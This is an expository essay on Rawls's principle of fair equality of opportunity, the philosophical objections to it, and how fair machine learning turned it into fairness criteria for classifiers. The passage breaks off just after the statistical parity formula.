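# Rawls's fair equality of opportunity and its use in fair machine learning as a rule for competitions

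## Formal equality of opportunity and what it leaves out

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that people should reach desirable positions in society, such as good jobs and university places, through competition on fair terms. It allows some positions to be better than others but rules out a caste system, which assigns them by birth. Philosophers disagree about what fair terms are. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls gave an influential and demanding answer, which he called fair equality of opportunity. It holds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever class they come from.

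Computer scientists later took up Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity in fair machine learning, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different social groups. They needed a rule for software that picks among applicants, but Rawls had been writing mainly about what happens to people long before they apply for anything, above all their schooling. Most disputes about whether his principle can guide such software arise from this difference. Rawls's principle keeps an older and weaker rule, formal equality of opportunity, and adds to it.

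### How software runs a competition

Here, a competition is any procedure that gives scarce positions to some applicants and not to others, such as a hiring round or a bank's sorting of loan applications.

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan set out the standard mathematics in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The software starts from an applicant's features, X: income, past repayments, exam grades, whatever the selector has on file. What the selector would like to know is the true label, Y, which for a loan equals 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Nobody knows Y at the moment of decision. But the lender has records of past borrowers that include both X and Y, and from these a learning algorithm estimates a score,

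r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with features x who turn out to have Y = 1. The prediction, Ŷ, follows from a cut-off t. If r(X) is above t, then Ŷ = 1 and the applicant gets the loan; otherwise Ŷ = 0. A lender who loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set t high.

To assess fairness, we also need a variable S for an applicant's social group, such as sex or race. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is 1, or P(Y = 1 | S = s). If 80 per cent of applicants in one group would repay and 60 per cent in another, the base rates are 80 and 60 per cent.

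This notation describes a fixed population and assumes that the lender's decisions based on X can't change anyone's Y. Real decisions often do change outcomes. *Classification* gives the example of a school that predicts a student will drop out and sends help, after which the student stays.

### The formal rule

Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to all applicants and go to those with the best relevant qualifications. A qualification is a developed ability or credential that bears on how well someone would do in the position now. The rule's old slogan is "careers open to talents", and the rule was originally meant to prevent people from getting positions through noble birth, guild privilege or family ties.

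The 2022 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes formal equality of opportunity as a rule that the selector must rank applicants by fitness for the post and take them from the top. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but breaks this rule unless the applicants are equally qualified or there is no affordable way to tell them apart. An autocracy can satisfy the rule if anyone may apply to be autocrat and the fittest applicant gets the post.

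"Qualified" is hard to define. On the encyclopedia's formulation, one applicant is more qualified than another if choosing her would do more for the legitimate aims of the enterprise, by means that are not themselves discriminatory. This does not rule out some surprising qualifications. For example, a law firm might pass over the applicant who is better at legal work and hire one from a wealthy family, because her rich friends will become clients and bring in revenue.

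In software, the same difficulty arises in choosing the target variable Y. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a hypothetical employer who wants to find applicants likely to accept a low salary. A system with that target would consistently give equal treatment to applicants who were equally likely to accept one, but its decisions would have little to do with merit as most people understand it. So the formal rule has only as much moral content as its chosen target.

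The vocabulary also varies. The encyclopedia's current entry, also titled *Equality of Opportunity*, calls selection of the best qualified "meritocratic" and uses "formal" mainly for less demanding rules, such as the absence of legal bars. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) use "formal" for selection on relevant qualifications, which is the more convenient usage for discussing software.

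### Removing group membership from the data

The simplest way to write the formal rule into software is to delete the sensitive feature, S. If sex and race are irrelevant to the job, the data should not contain them. Computer scientists call this fairness through blindness, or fairness through unawareness. In slides for a Stanford probability course, Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) describe the method as excluding the sensitive feature and, preferably, its proxies, such as name and zip code. They add that the law requires blindness to some categories in domains like lending.

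Arif Khan and colleagues think the measure can still do some good, because it requires someone to list explicitly what is irrelevant. The list can go beyond race and sex. New York City, for instance, requires employers to ignore applicants' credit histories when hiring, so a hiring algorithm that complies with the law must ignore them too.

Deleting a column rarely deletes the information in it. When *Classification* was written, visiting pinterest.com had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many, which together allow a fairly accurate guess. If a classifier relied on S, removing S and retraining on the remaining features will produce an essentially equivalent classifier that uses a redundant encoding of S, a combination of other features that carries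 the same information. Large datasets generally contain a good redundant encoding, though a small set of hand-picked features may not.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined a more elaborate version, in which engineers use group membership to train a classifier that then makes decisions without it. They found that unequal treatment comes back indirectly when other features correlate with group membership. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes one such case, in which a "gender-blind" algorithm disadvantaged long-haired men as well as women, but favoured women with short hair.

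Human selectors can also undermine blindness by guessing at what has been hidden from them. The American "Ban the Box" campaign sought laws to remove the question about criminal records from job application forms, so that employers would judge people on their qualifications first. According to field studies that Arif Khan and colleagues cite, employers who lacked this information fell back on assumptions about groups, which hurt young Black men with no record and helped white applicants who had one.

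These are all faults in how the formal rule is carried out, and better engineering or better law might fix some of them. A different complaint is about what the rule allows even when everyone follows it perfectly.

### The warrior society

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made that complaint in his essay *The Idea of Equality* (1962), using a widely retold story. A society gives great prestige to its warriors, whose duties demand physical strength. Warriors used to come only from certain wealthy families. Egalitarian reformers then let anyone enter a suitable competition for a place, but the wealthy families still supply virtually all the warriors, because poverty has left everyone else undernourished and therefore weak.

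The reformers protest that nothing has really changed. The wealthy answer that the poor now have the opportunity, and that it is simply bad luck that they fail the test. They say nobody is kept out for being poor, because "we exclude people for being weak", and unfortunately the poor are also weak. Williams thought most people would find this reply feeble, even cynical. Everyone knows that poverty causes the undernourishment that makes the poor weak, and everyone supposes that the society could do something about the distribution of wealth, so it is disingenuous to call their weakness bad luck.

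The contest can fully satisfy the formal rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 wealthy and 800 poor candidates compete for 100 places, and 90 of the wealthy and 10 of the poor are strong enough for the work. The base rates are 45 per cent and 1.25 per cent. A test with Ŷ = Y for every candidate picks exactly those 100 people and makes no mistakes in either group. Deleting S from the file would not change any decision, because the test measures only strength. A wealthy candidate is still 36 times as likely as a poor one to become a warrior.

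The warrior society's test is accurate, so a better test would not answer the objection to that society. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, in a passage that Arif Khan and colleagues quote, insists that the warriors' children "really are the most likely to grow into the best adult warriors". A test that misjudges one group is a different problem. It breaches the formal rule, which demands an accurate measure of everyone's relevant qualifications, and the remedy is a better test. Khan and colleagues offer the SAT, the American university admissions test, as an example. They argue that students who can afford a lot of preparation get scores that overstate their promise, while students who cannot afford it get scores that understate theirs. In support, their 2022 paper reproduces a chart of score gaps between racial groups. This is weak evidence, because a gap in scores does not by itself show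 that the scores mispredict anyone's performance at university.

The "warriors' children" are Fishkin's addition. *What is equal opportunity?* (Fishkin 2014), a blog post about his book *Bottlenecks*, describes two hereditary castes and a contest for sixteen-year-olds. The warriors' children win because they have in effect trained for it all their lives, and they are also better fed and more confident. The change matters more than it seems to, because there is no obvious remedy for the advantage of growing up among warriors, as there is for hunger.

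The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point by adding remedies to the story one at a time. Suppose the society feeds everyone properly. The schools of the wealthy still teach agility and swordplay, so the society adds these lessons to all the other schools. Wealthy families then hire private sword tutors whom the poor cannot afford. At each stage, someone can reasonably say that opportunity is now equal, and someone else can point to a remaining advantage. Fishkin doubts that this series of remedies has an acceptable end. Parents have some legitimate liberty in how they raise their children, and even if a state took all children away and brought them up together, as in Plato's *Republic*, different children would still need different things.

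Williams concluded only that a system falls short of equality of opportunity if places go disproportionately to some sections of society and the others face a disadvantage that further reform could remove. He thought the eleven-plus, the exam that then selected English children for grammar schools, failed this standard because children of professional families did better than working-class children, and much of the difference came from their surroundings. Giving two children, Smith and Jones, the same exam at eleven compares Smith as shaped by good conditions with Jones as shaped by bad but curable ones. Williams attributed those conditions to society and did not count them as part of who the children are.

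### Before and after the contest

Arif Khan and colleagues sort the defects of the formal rule by when they arise. The "before" problem, which Williams's story illustrates, is that people may use whatever privilege they have to acquire qualifications before a competition, which then rewards those qualifications. The rule forbids selectors to reward wealth itself but allows them to reward qualifications gained through wealth, as long as these make someone better at the job.

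The "after" problem is that the result of one competition usually affects the next. The person who gets a job also gets training and experience, which make her a stronger candidate for later jobs, while the people she beat get neither. Losses also accumulate. A lender accurately assesses an applicant with a bad credit score and offers only a loan at a ruinous interest rate. The rate makes default more likely, and default lowers the score, so the next accurate assessment leads to an even worse offer.

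Classification takes the link between applicants' features X and their outcomes Y as given and measures only how well the predictions Ŷ match Y. This assumption of a fixed population is a problem here because it leaves out how applicants came to have their X and how today's Ŷ will affect the X and Y they bring to the next competition. An engineer can improve a lending model's accuracy for years without having to consider either.

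A formally fair competition can compound earlier discrimination and hide it, as in an example from investment banking. A bank discriminates early on by giving men better professional opportunities than women, who end up with fewer responsibilities, smaller portfolios and slower promotions. The bank then fills a senior post through a formally fair competition. The men tend to win because they have better records, and the winners gain further experience, which widens the gap in records by the next round. After some years, the difference in qualifications appears to explain the difference in careers, and the original discrimination is no longer visible. Arif Khan and colleagues call this "discrimination laundering", a term they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson was writing about race, and her point was partly legal, since the law forbids employers to discriminate in who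 receives on-the-job training but allows them to prefer people who have had it.

Laundering also defeats a natural way of checking for bias. An auditor might compare men and women with identical records and ask whether the bank promotes them at the same rate, that is, whether

P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, S = woman)

for every record x. In the example the two sides are equal, and the auditor finds nothing. *Classification* has a general warning about such comparisons, which is that one must take care not to hold constant the very thing through which the discrimination works. In the bank, that thing is the record. But an auditor who ignores records has a problem too, because the senior post may really require the experience they show.

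### Fair contests and fair lives

The investment bank's contest is fair, even though its women employees have had unfair careers. Arif Khan and colleagues, drawing heavily on Fishkin's book, explain this contrast by distinguishing two principles. Under the principle of fair contests, competitions should be open to all and selectors should judge competitors only on relevant merits. The principle of fair life chances applies to a person's whole life. Under it, nobody's prospects should depend on morally irrelevant facts, such as the family they were born into. In 2022, Khan and colleagues judged that fair machine learning had based its measures almost entirely on the first principle and had almost entirely overlooked the second.

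They also take from Fishkin a list of three places where opportunity can be equal or unequal. The first is the decision point, where someone decides who gets a job or a loan. The second is developmental opportunities, such as the schooling, training and early jobs through which people acquire qualifications. The third is the whole range of opportunities open to a person over a lifetime. Formal equality of opportunity applies only to the decision point.

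Fishkin uses the Winter Olympics as an example. Unbiased judges at the tryouts would make the decision point fair. But when he wrote, the United States had only two tracks for bobsled, luge and skeleton, in Lake Placid, New York, and Park City, Utah, and nobody becomes world-class in these sports without training on one. He also imagines a girl in Florida who could have been a champion skier if she had grown up in Utah with parents who loved the sport. She never tries out, and she doesn't feel thwarted, because she never formed the ambition. Unequal developmental opportunity can therefore affect how much people want a position as well as how good they would be at it. This is a difficulty for any principle that, like Rawls's, treats willingness as a fair basis for success.

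The Florida girl's case is bearable because of the third place on the list, since skiing is only one of many paths open to her. In the warriors' society, people must pass a single test to get anything worth having. Fishkin calls a requirement that controls access to many opportunities a bottleneck; a college degree is one if most jobs demand it. He said on a podcast from the University of Chicago's Stone Center (2025) that most theories start by bundling all opportunities together and asking who has more. He would rather ask why so much depends on a few tests. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't settle who should pass the tests that remain, a question Fishkin calls unavoidable.

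### A constraint on selectors, or a description of a society

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity begins by separating two kinds of claim. The first is a constraint that limits the criteria a selector may use. For example, an employer must not reject applicants for their race. An employer can comply with that today, whatever the rest of society is like. The second describes a state of affairs across a whole society, such as one where social class does not hinder anyone's overall prospects. No single employer can bring that about or be solely to blame for its absence. Philosophers call the first version "deontic" and the second "telic", from the Greek for duty and for goal.

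In Williams's warrior society, the wealthy are right that the new contest respects the constraint, but birth still matters there, as the reformers say. Williams agreed with the reformers about what "equality of opportunity" means, but his remedy was to change the distribution of wealth, not to have the judges pick weaker warriors.

The encyclopedia describes two ways the two versions can still bear on each other. A constraint may be a means to the state of affairs, as when someone supports a ban on sex discrimination in hiring because women's prospects will otherwise stay lower than men's. Or the constraint may hold only if the state of affairs exists. On this view, universities should take the best-qualified candidates only if all the candidates had equal opportunities to become qualified. The conditional view is attractive, but if the condition fails, the university loses its reason for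 ranking applicants by qualifications without gaining a reason to rank them in any other particular way.

*Relative notions of fairness* compares three views of equality of opportunity by who must act and who bears the cost. On the narrow view, decision-makers treat similarly qualified people similarly, and nobody bears a cost for the sake of disadvantaged groups. On the broad view, which the chapter credits to Rawls, government arranges schools and other basic institutions so that people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well, and taxpayers fund this continuously. On the middle view, decision-makers discount differences between applicants that come from past injustice, and they bear the cost or pass it on. The middle view has a similar aim to the broad one but pursues it through the decisions that the narrow view governs.

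Anyone who holds the middle view has to say which differences to discount. The economist John Roemer framed this as asking when the competition starts. A university might reasonably decide that it hasn't started yet for eighteen-year-olds, since they didn't choose their parents or schools. An employer filling a senior post might say that the candidates have been competing fairly for twenty years, but the women at the investment bank would disagree.

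## What Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires

Rawls wrote that fairness depends on social conditions such as fair opportunity "extending backward in time". The political philosopher Clare Chambers quotes this phrase as an explicit example of looking backwards from the moment of competition.

### The wording

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) accepts formal equality of opportunity and adds that everyone should have a fair chance of reaching the positions it opens. By this he means that people with the same "talent and ability" and the same "willingness" to use them should have "the same prospects of success", whatever their "initial place in the social system".

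Fair equality of opportunity keeps the formal requirement of open positions, which Rawls defends mainly by the harm to those excluded rather than by efficiency. They would lose not only pay but also the self-realisation that comes from doing skilled and responsible work well, which he counts as "one of the main forms of human good". He would therefore forbid closing certain offices to certain groups even if it made everyone better off, as he concedes it might, since the restricted offices might still attract superior talent.

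"Talent and ability" seems to mean what people start with. Rawls introduces the sentence by assuming "a distribution of natural assets", and then refers to people who are "similarly motivated and endowed". But the same paragraph mentions "abilities and skills", which sounds like what people have already developed. Critics have emphasized this ambiguity.

The "willingness" clause allows equally talented people to end up in different positions because they want different things. In the earlier of the two Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entries on equality of opportunity, Richard Arneson gives the example of two equally talented schoolgirls, one of whom wants to attend a selective college and works for it while the other avoids her classwork. If only the first gets in, the second has no complaint. Rawls was uneasy about this clause because he thought that even the willingness to make an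 effort depends on "happy family and social circumstances", so people do not fully deserve credit for it.

"Prospects" are chances, and Rawls assesses them for representative people in each starting position. In effect, the test compares groups, for example the rates at which equally talented and equally willing children from poor and rich families become judges.

The "initial place" is mainly a person's class of origin. *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls's late summary of his theory, specifies the class people are born into and grow up in "until the age of reason". Rawls never defines class exactly. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that he also writes of "income class" and "sectors of society", and that these can differ, since a society could pay everyone the same and still have a hierarchy of rank that gave some families more opportunities. The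 entry sensibly suggests that class includes income but is not limited to it.

### The social and natural lotteries

Rawls reaches the principle by asking what is wrong with a free market in which careers are open to talents. He objects that people's shares then depend on undeserved luck, both in whether they are born into a rich or poor family (the social lottery) and in the talents they are born with (what he calls the natural lottery).

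A society can respond to each lottery or leave it alone, which gives four possible systems.

| | Any efficient market outcome is acceptable | Inequalities must benefit the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| **Careers open to talents** | System of natural liberty | Natural aristocracy |
| **Fair equality of opportunity** | Liberal equality | Democratic equality |

Fair equality of opportunity is Rawls's response to the social lottery. On its own it produces liberal equality, which he thinks is unstable because anyone who objects to the social lottery will, on reflection, also object to the natural lottery. Even if fair equality of opportunity worked perfectly, wealth would follow the distribution of natural abilities, and he sees no more reason to allow that than to let wealth follow class. He therefore adds the difference principle, under which inequalities of income and authority are just only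 if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He calls the combination democratic equality, and it is the system he defends.

Rawls calls both lotteries "arbitrary from a moral point of view". T. M. Scanlon, in his lecture *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy* (2013), argues that this means only that a trait does not justify special rewards by itself. On this reading, a hospital may still choose its surgeons for their talent and pay them well, if the arrangement has benefits that justify the inequality. Readers often conclude instead that Rawls thinks nothing should depend on talent, but Scanlon's reading fits the text better. The difference principle permits higher rewards for scarce talents, and Rawls writes that the natural distribution "is neither just nor unjust", though how institutions deal with it can be either.

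### One pair of children

Two girls from the same city, Ruth and Clara, have the same native talent for medicine and are equally willing to work at it. Ruth's mother cleans offices and Clara's is a surgeon. If girls like Clara have a 60 per cent chance of becoming doctors and girls like Ruth have a 20 per cent chance, their society violates fair equality of opportunity, even if every medical school admits students strictly on their grades.

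Now suppose that class no longer makes any difference and that Clara has far more native talent for medicine than Ruth. Clara's chance is again 60 per cent and Ruth's is again 20 per cent, but this time the principle allows the gap. The chances are the same in both societies, so nobody could tell from them alone which society was unfair.

Luck egalitarians would object to both. They hold that only choices people are responsible for may make their prospects unequal, and Ruth chose neither her talent nor her mother's job. Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989) defends a version of this view in which people should have equal opportunity for welfare but may end up worse off through voluntary risks, negligence or a taste for expensive things. G. A. Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* distinguishes three forms of equality of opportunity. The "bourgeois" form removes legal restrictions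 and prejudice. The "left-liberal" form, which resembles Rawls's principle, also removes the effects of a poor upbringing. The form Cohen prefers, which he calls socialist, corrects for differences in native talent too.

A luck egalitarian need not want medical schools to admit Ruth ahead of Clara. Patients have an interest in good doctors, and a society could instead arrange pay and other benefits so that Ruth's life goes as well as Clara's. Rawls also limits what Clara may gain from her talent, but he lets her keep a higher income for life if paying doctors that much improves the position of the least advantaged. A luck egalitarian would still consider the gap between the two women unfair to Ruth, though perhaps worth accepting. The two views agree about a third case, in which the girls match in class and talent and Ruth simply prefers an easier life, although a luck egalitarian would want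 to know where that preference came from.

### The basic structure and its institutions

Rawls's principles regulate the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions taken together as one scheme. His examples are the legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He starts with these institutions because they affect people's lives so deeply and from birth. To find principles for them, he imagines people choosing their society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class or natural talents, so that nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage.

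Rawls explains the role of fair equality of opportunity in this scheme by comparing a criminal trial with gambling. A trial has an independent standard of success, which is whether its verdict matches what the defendant did, and even a careful court can get it wrong. A series of fair bets has no such standard, so any final distribution of the money is fair if nobody cheated and everyone played willingly. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. He wants the distribution of jobs and incomes to work the same way, so that nobody has to keep track of who has what and whether they should have it. But the comparison holds only if people start on fair terms, which fair equality of opportunity is meant to guarantee. He also warns that intuitions about dividing goods among known individuals may be a poor guide to designing a society.

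Rawls thinks government should secure equal chances of education and culture for people with similar endowments and motivation, either by running public schools or by subsidising private ones. Schools should be designed to "even out class barriers". Government should also police the conduct of firms and private associations, and prevent monopolistic restrictions that block access to desirable positions. In the *Restatement*, Rawls adds general healthcare to these requirements.

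Fair equality of opportunity also concerns wealth, because large fortunes undermine its other requirements. Rawls proposes taxes on inheritances and gifts, perhaps at rates that rise with how much the recipient gets, and limits on what people may bequeath. These measures are meant to spread property widely and prevent concentrations of power, not to raise revenue. Rawls thinks inequality beyond some limit endangers the institutions of fair opportunity, but he leaves the limit to political judgment guided by "theory, good sense, and plain hunch".

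Rawls lets the difference principle guide the allocation of educational resources, so equal chances in education require neither equal spending on each pupil nor the most spending on the cleverest. Extra attention to gifted pupils is permissible if and only if it improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured. He adds that education enables people to enjoy their society's culture and to have a secure sense of their own worth, and he thinks this role is at least as important as training them for work.

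### Why the family gets in the way

Rawls says that a society can carry out the principle only imperfectly "as long as some form of the family exists", because parents influence how far children develop their abilities and whether they try. He therefore thinks it is impossible in practice to give similarly endowed people fully equal chances.

Part of the problem disappears if the principle compares only classes. Suppose half the parents in every class encourage their children to study and half don't. Among equally gifted children, 80 per cent of those with encouraging parents and 40 per cent of the others enter a profession. The average is 60 per cent in every class, so fair equality of opportunity holds between classes even though a child's chances depend heavily on her parents. Rawls accepts this result. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as odd, because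 Rawls's stated idea was that people with similar abilities should have similar life chances, and a child whose parents neglect her schooling is no more responsible for that than a child whose parents are poor.

Late in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks, "Is the family to be abolished then?" He says that equal opportunity, taken by itself, leans toward abolishing it, but that the rest of his theory makes this much less urgent. Under the difference principle, the luck of the better off also benefits the worse off, so people can more easily accept unequal starts. This is a reason to tolerate the remaining inequality of opportunity, but it does not reduce it.

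Other philosophers have tried to say which advantages parents may give their children. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose view Arneson's encyclopedia entry summarises, defend reading bedtime stories, even though it gives some children an advantage, because such activities are essential to the relationship between parent and child. Expensive private schooling isn't essential to that relationship, so a society could tax or even ban it without damaging the relationship. Arneson thinks that in principle no such limits are necessary, because a society could let wealthy parents pay for all the tutors they like and give equivalent help to every other child with the same talent. This would be enormously expensive, and he doubts that the gain in fairness would be worth the cost. So the conflict is about money as well as liberty, and the principle has to be ranked against other goals.

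### The order of priority

Rawls ranks his principles in lexical order, meaning that a higher principle must be satisfied before a lower one applies. Basic liberties such as free speech and the vote come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle. Efficiency and the total sum of advantages come last. A government therefore may not restrict the vote to improve opportunity, or sacrifice fair opportunity to raise incomes, even those of the poor. Fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle are the two parts of Rawls's second principle. He originally listed the difference principle first, despite its lower priority, but his essay *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* (1985) lists fair equality of opportunity first.

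Rawls accepts an inequality of opportunity only if it enhances the opportunities of the people who have less. Edmund Burke had defended the rule of great families, and Hegel had defended primogeniture, on the ground that a secure governing class benefits everyone. Rawls replies that even if this is true, they would need to show that removing the privileges would leave the disadvantaged with still fewer opportunities. Showing that the privileges give the poor a higher standard of living would not be enough.

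### Arneson's objections

This ranking is one of the main targets of Arneson's *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999), probably the best-known attack on the principle. Arneson argues that fair equality of opportunity is both too weak and too strong, and that it makes an unjustified concession to meritocracy. Lars Lindblom's *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2018) answers each charge.

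To show that the principle is too weak, Arneson describes a society that raises everyone to believe it is unladylike for women to seek most positions of advantage, so only men want them. Any woman with the same talent and ambition as a man would have the same prospects, so the principle appears to be satisfied. Fishkin's example of a girl in Florida who never thinks of skiing raises the same difficulty, but there the missing ambition is explained by geography rather than prejudice.

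Lindblom replies that Rawls made the basic structure his subject partly because it shapes people's "aims, aspirations, and character" from the start of life, so a principle for the basic structure must cover how ambitions form. This shows that Rawls had reason to condemn Arneson's society. But Rawls's sentence compares people who are already equally willing and sets no condition on how they became so. Arneson proposed adding a requirement that the upbringing and education that shape ambition be free of bigotry and unfairness. Lindblom thinks the principle already includes this requirement, so they disagree mostly about whether to call it an interpretation or an amendment.

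The objection that the principle is too strong starts with its lexical priority. Taken literally, this priority bars a society from spending money to raise the incomes of the worst off as long as that money could improve fair opportunity "even by the tiniest fraction". Arneson imagines a society that has nearly achieved fair opportunity, except that talented children from the upper middle class have slightly worse prospects than equally talented children from the very richest homes. The principle would require this society to help the upper middle class before the poor, which seems absurd.

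Lindblom finds the example peculiar because, if this is the only inequality of opportunity left, talented poor children must already have better prospects than upper-middle-class ones. That is hard to explain unless the cause is something like antisemitism. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the problem remains if we instead imagine small gaps between each class and the next. We can still ask why closing the highest gap should come before feeding anyone better.

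In his more important reply, Lindblom borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Priority in design means that fair opportunity ranks above the difference principle in the ideal of a just society. Priority in implementation means that a government must finish achieving fair opportunity before it spends anything on the difference principle. Lindblom accepts the first and calls the second "a bad and rather irrational idea". If the poor are very badly off and the failure of opportunity is minor, the money should go to the poor.

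This makes the theory more plausible, but it is doubtful as a reading of Rawls. He wrote that the ranking in ideal theory also guides action in unjust societies and "identifies which limitations need to be dealt with first", though he expected the ranking to fail in extreme cases. Lindblom anticipates this objection to the reading and says that a follower of Rawls could reject priority in implementation even if Rawls accepted it.

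Arneson's other examples of how the principle is too strong involve small acts of discrimination. In one, a few gay people want to set up a business in which everyone is gay. The principle seems to forbid this as firmly as it forbids a heterosexual majority from excluding gay people from most good jobs. In another, winter resorts prefer Norwegian applicants to equally skilled applicants of Asian ancestry because they rely on group averages. Arneson would allow such discrimination if it expressed no hostility and did no significant harm.

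Lindblom answers that fair opportunity is meant to secure people's standing as free and equal citizens. An all-gay firm in a homophobic society does not threaten anybody's standing and may improve that of its members, but it would be worrying if every firm hired only members of its own group. These verdicts are sensible, but they rest on a different test from Rawls's. Lindblom counts unequal prospects for equal talent as a violation only when they lower someone's standing, a condition that Rawls's wording does not include. Samuel Freeman, a prominent interpreter of Rawls, goes further and denies that Rawls required equal chances for the equally endowed. On his reading, everyone, and especially the disadvantaged, should have opportunities to develop their talents. Arneson, in his encyclopedia entry, calls this formulation "weak tea" and keeps to the stronger one. Rawls's sentence about "the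 same prospects" supports Arneson's reading, although it also leaves the principle more exposed to Arneson's objections.

### Talent, merit and self-realisation

Arneson's remaining objection is that in Rawls's system "fairness to talent trumps fairness to the worst off". The principle especially helps gifted children from poor homes compete with gifted children from rich ones. It does much less for children with little marketable talent, who will lose to both groups.

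Lindblom thinks Arneson conflates two ideas of meritocracy. The first is that talented people should enjoy better fortune because of their talent, and the second is that jobs should go to the people best qualified to do them. Rawls accepts only the second, which a utilitarian or someone who wanted to pay all workers the same could also accept. Scanlon's account of why selection on merit is fair supports this answer to Arneson. If a well-paid post is justified because everyone gains when a skilled person fills it, then filling it some other way removes the justification for the pay. This argument doesn't depend on what talented people deserve. Rawls himself disliked meritocratic societies, in which equality of opportunity means "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind", and relied on the difference principle to prevent one.

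So Rawls does not believe that talent deserves reward, but this doesn't explain why a fair chance at good positions should take priority over the incomes of the poor. Lindblom objects that the alternative, which Arneson calls the Priority View, permits or forbids discrimination according to whether it helps the worst off. It would therefore have to permit a university's cap on Jewish students if the cap helped the worst off. This is a good argument for an independent rule against discrimination. But formal equality of opportunity already contains such a rule, and one could give that rule priority without giving the same priority to equal prospects across classes.

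A more direct defence starts from Rawls's remark about self-realisation. Robert Taylor developed it in *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2004), drawing on what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. This is roughly the claim that people enjoy using their developed abilities and prefer complex activities to simple ones. If demanding work is a central part of a good life, money does not make up for being shut out of it. Seana Shiffrin's *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle* (2004) likewise appeals to the importance of work in people's lives to explain why access to it should rank so high.

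The appeal to self-realisation explains well why jobs are more than a source of income, but it is less clear that it supports equal prospects for the equally talented. People with modest talents also have abilities to develop, and someone who cared most about self-realisation might spend the money on making dull jobs more interesting. Lindblom avoids this appeal because Rawls, in his later work, wanted principles that citizens could accept whatever their idea of a good life, and not everyone thinks a good life requires complex work. Lindblom relies instead on equal citizenship, which avoids that dispute but, as the example of the all-gay firm showed, also changes what the principle demands.

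### Race and gender

Rawls's definition mentions class but omits race and gender. Shiffrin observed that neither of Rawls's two principles of justice expressly bans racial discrimination. The requirement of open positions does forbid an employer from turning away Black applicants, but it does not address inequalities that arise before people apply. Suppose two daughters of bus drivers, one Black and one white, have the same talent and the same willingness to use it, but the Black girl's school is much worse because the city's schools are segregated. Because the girls come from the same class, a principle about class of origin does not address the inequality between them.

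Rawls had some reason for the omission, since he was describing a just society. He thought that inequalities founded on race or sex were "seldom, if ever, to the advantage of the less favored", so a just society would ordinarily have none to regulate. His reasoning is little help in applying the principle to a society that does have them.

The principle can be widened using Rawls's own wording in *A Theory of Justice*, where the phrase "initial place in the social system" is broader than the *Restatement*'s "social class of origin". In section 16, Rawls says that where unequal basic rights rest on fixed natural characteristics, the resulting positions count as "starting places in the basic structure", and he names sex, race and culture as examples. It is a short step from there to counting race and sex as starting places wherever they affect a child's prospects, even where the law treats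 people equally.

His later writings go some way in this direction for gender. In the *Restatement*, sex is among the facts that the veil of ignorance hides. Rawls also says that family law needs special provisions so that the work of bearing and raising children does not fall more heavily on women, "thereby undermining fair equality of opportunity". Lindblom uses these passages to argue that the principle already covers gender. They are good evidence of what Rawls came to think, although he never rewrote his definition to match.

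Most proposals for widening the principle keep talent and willingness as the permitted grounds for unequal prospects and add to the list of forbidden ones. In his entry, Arneson illustrates the principle with two people who differ in ethnicity as well as their parents' wealth. Citing the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, he also considers a modified version that would be violated whenever a prejudiced upbringing had reduced someone's ambition. Lindblom appeals to equal citizenship to explain where the list should stop. The philosopher David Edmonds asked what distinguishes skin colour from toe size, if people with small toes also turned out to be worse off. Lindblom answers that skin colour, unlike toe size, has often affected people's social standing.

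Even a wider principle of equal prospects would not replace the ban on discrimination. In his entry, Arneson imagines two hostile groups of equal size and wealth, each of which hires only its own members. Their overall prospects are equal because each group is excluded from one half of the economy and privileged in the other. Every hiring decision is still discriminatory, and only the requirement of open positions forbids this.

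Widening the principle to cover inequalities of race and sex also makes it harder to apply. Rawls warned that such inequalities "multiply relevant positions". With three classes, four racial groups and two sexes, there are 24 starting places to compare. For each one, someone has to estimate the prospects of people with the same talent and willingness to use it.

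## How fair machine learning turned the principle into a rule for competitions

By 2009, economists had a formula for comparing the prospects of people who differ in background but are alike in everything that may justify inequality. In 2016, computer scientists published a similar-looking formula for checking whether software discriminates and named it after equality of opportunity. Two years later, another group combined the two formulas and concluded that a standard check on software was a special case of Rawls's principle. By 2021, the principle also had a plain-language version, a rule for what a competition should measure.

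### Equal opportunity as an error rate

A White House report of 2016 called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, cited this demand and complained that nobody had a vetted method for meeting it. (Supervised learning means training software on past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans.) They dismissed blindness because of redundant encodings. They also rejected statistical parity, which requires a selector to accept each group at the same rate:

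P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

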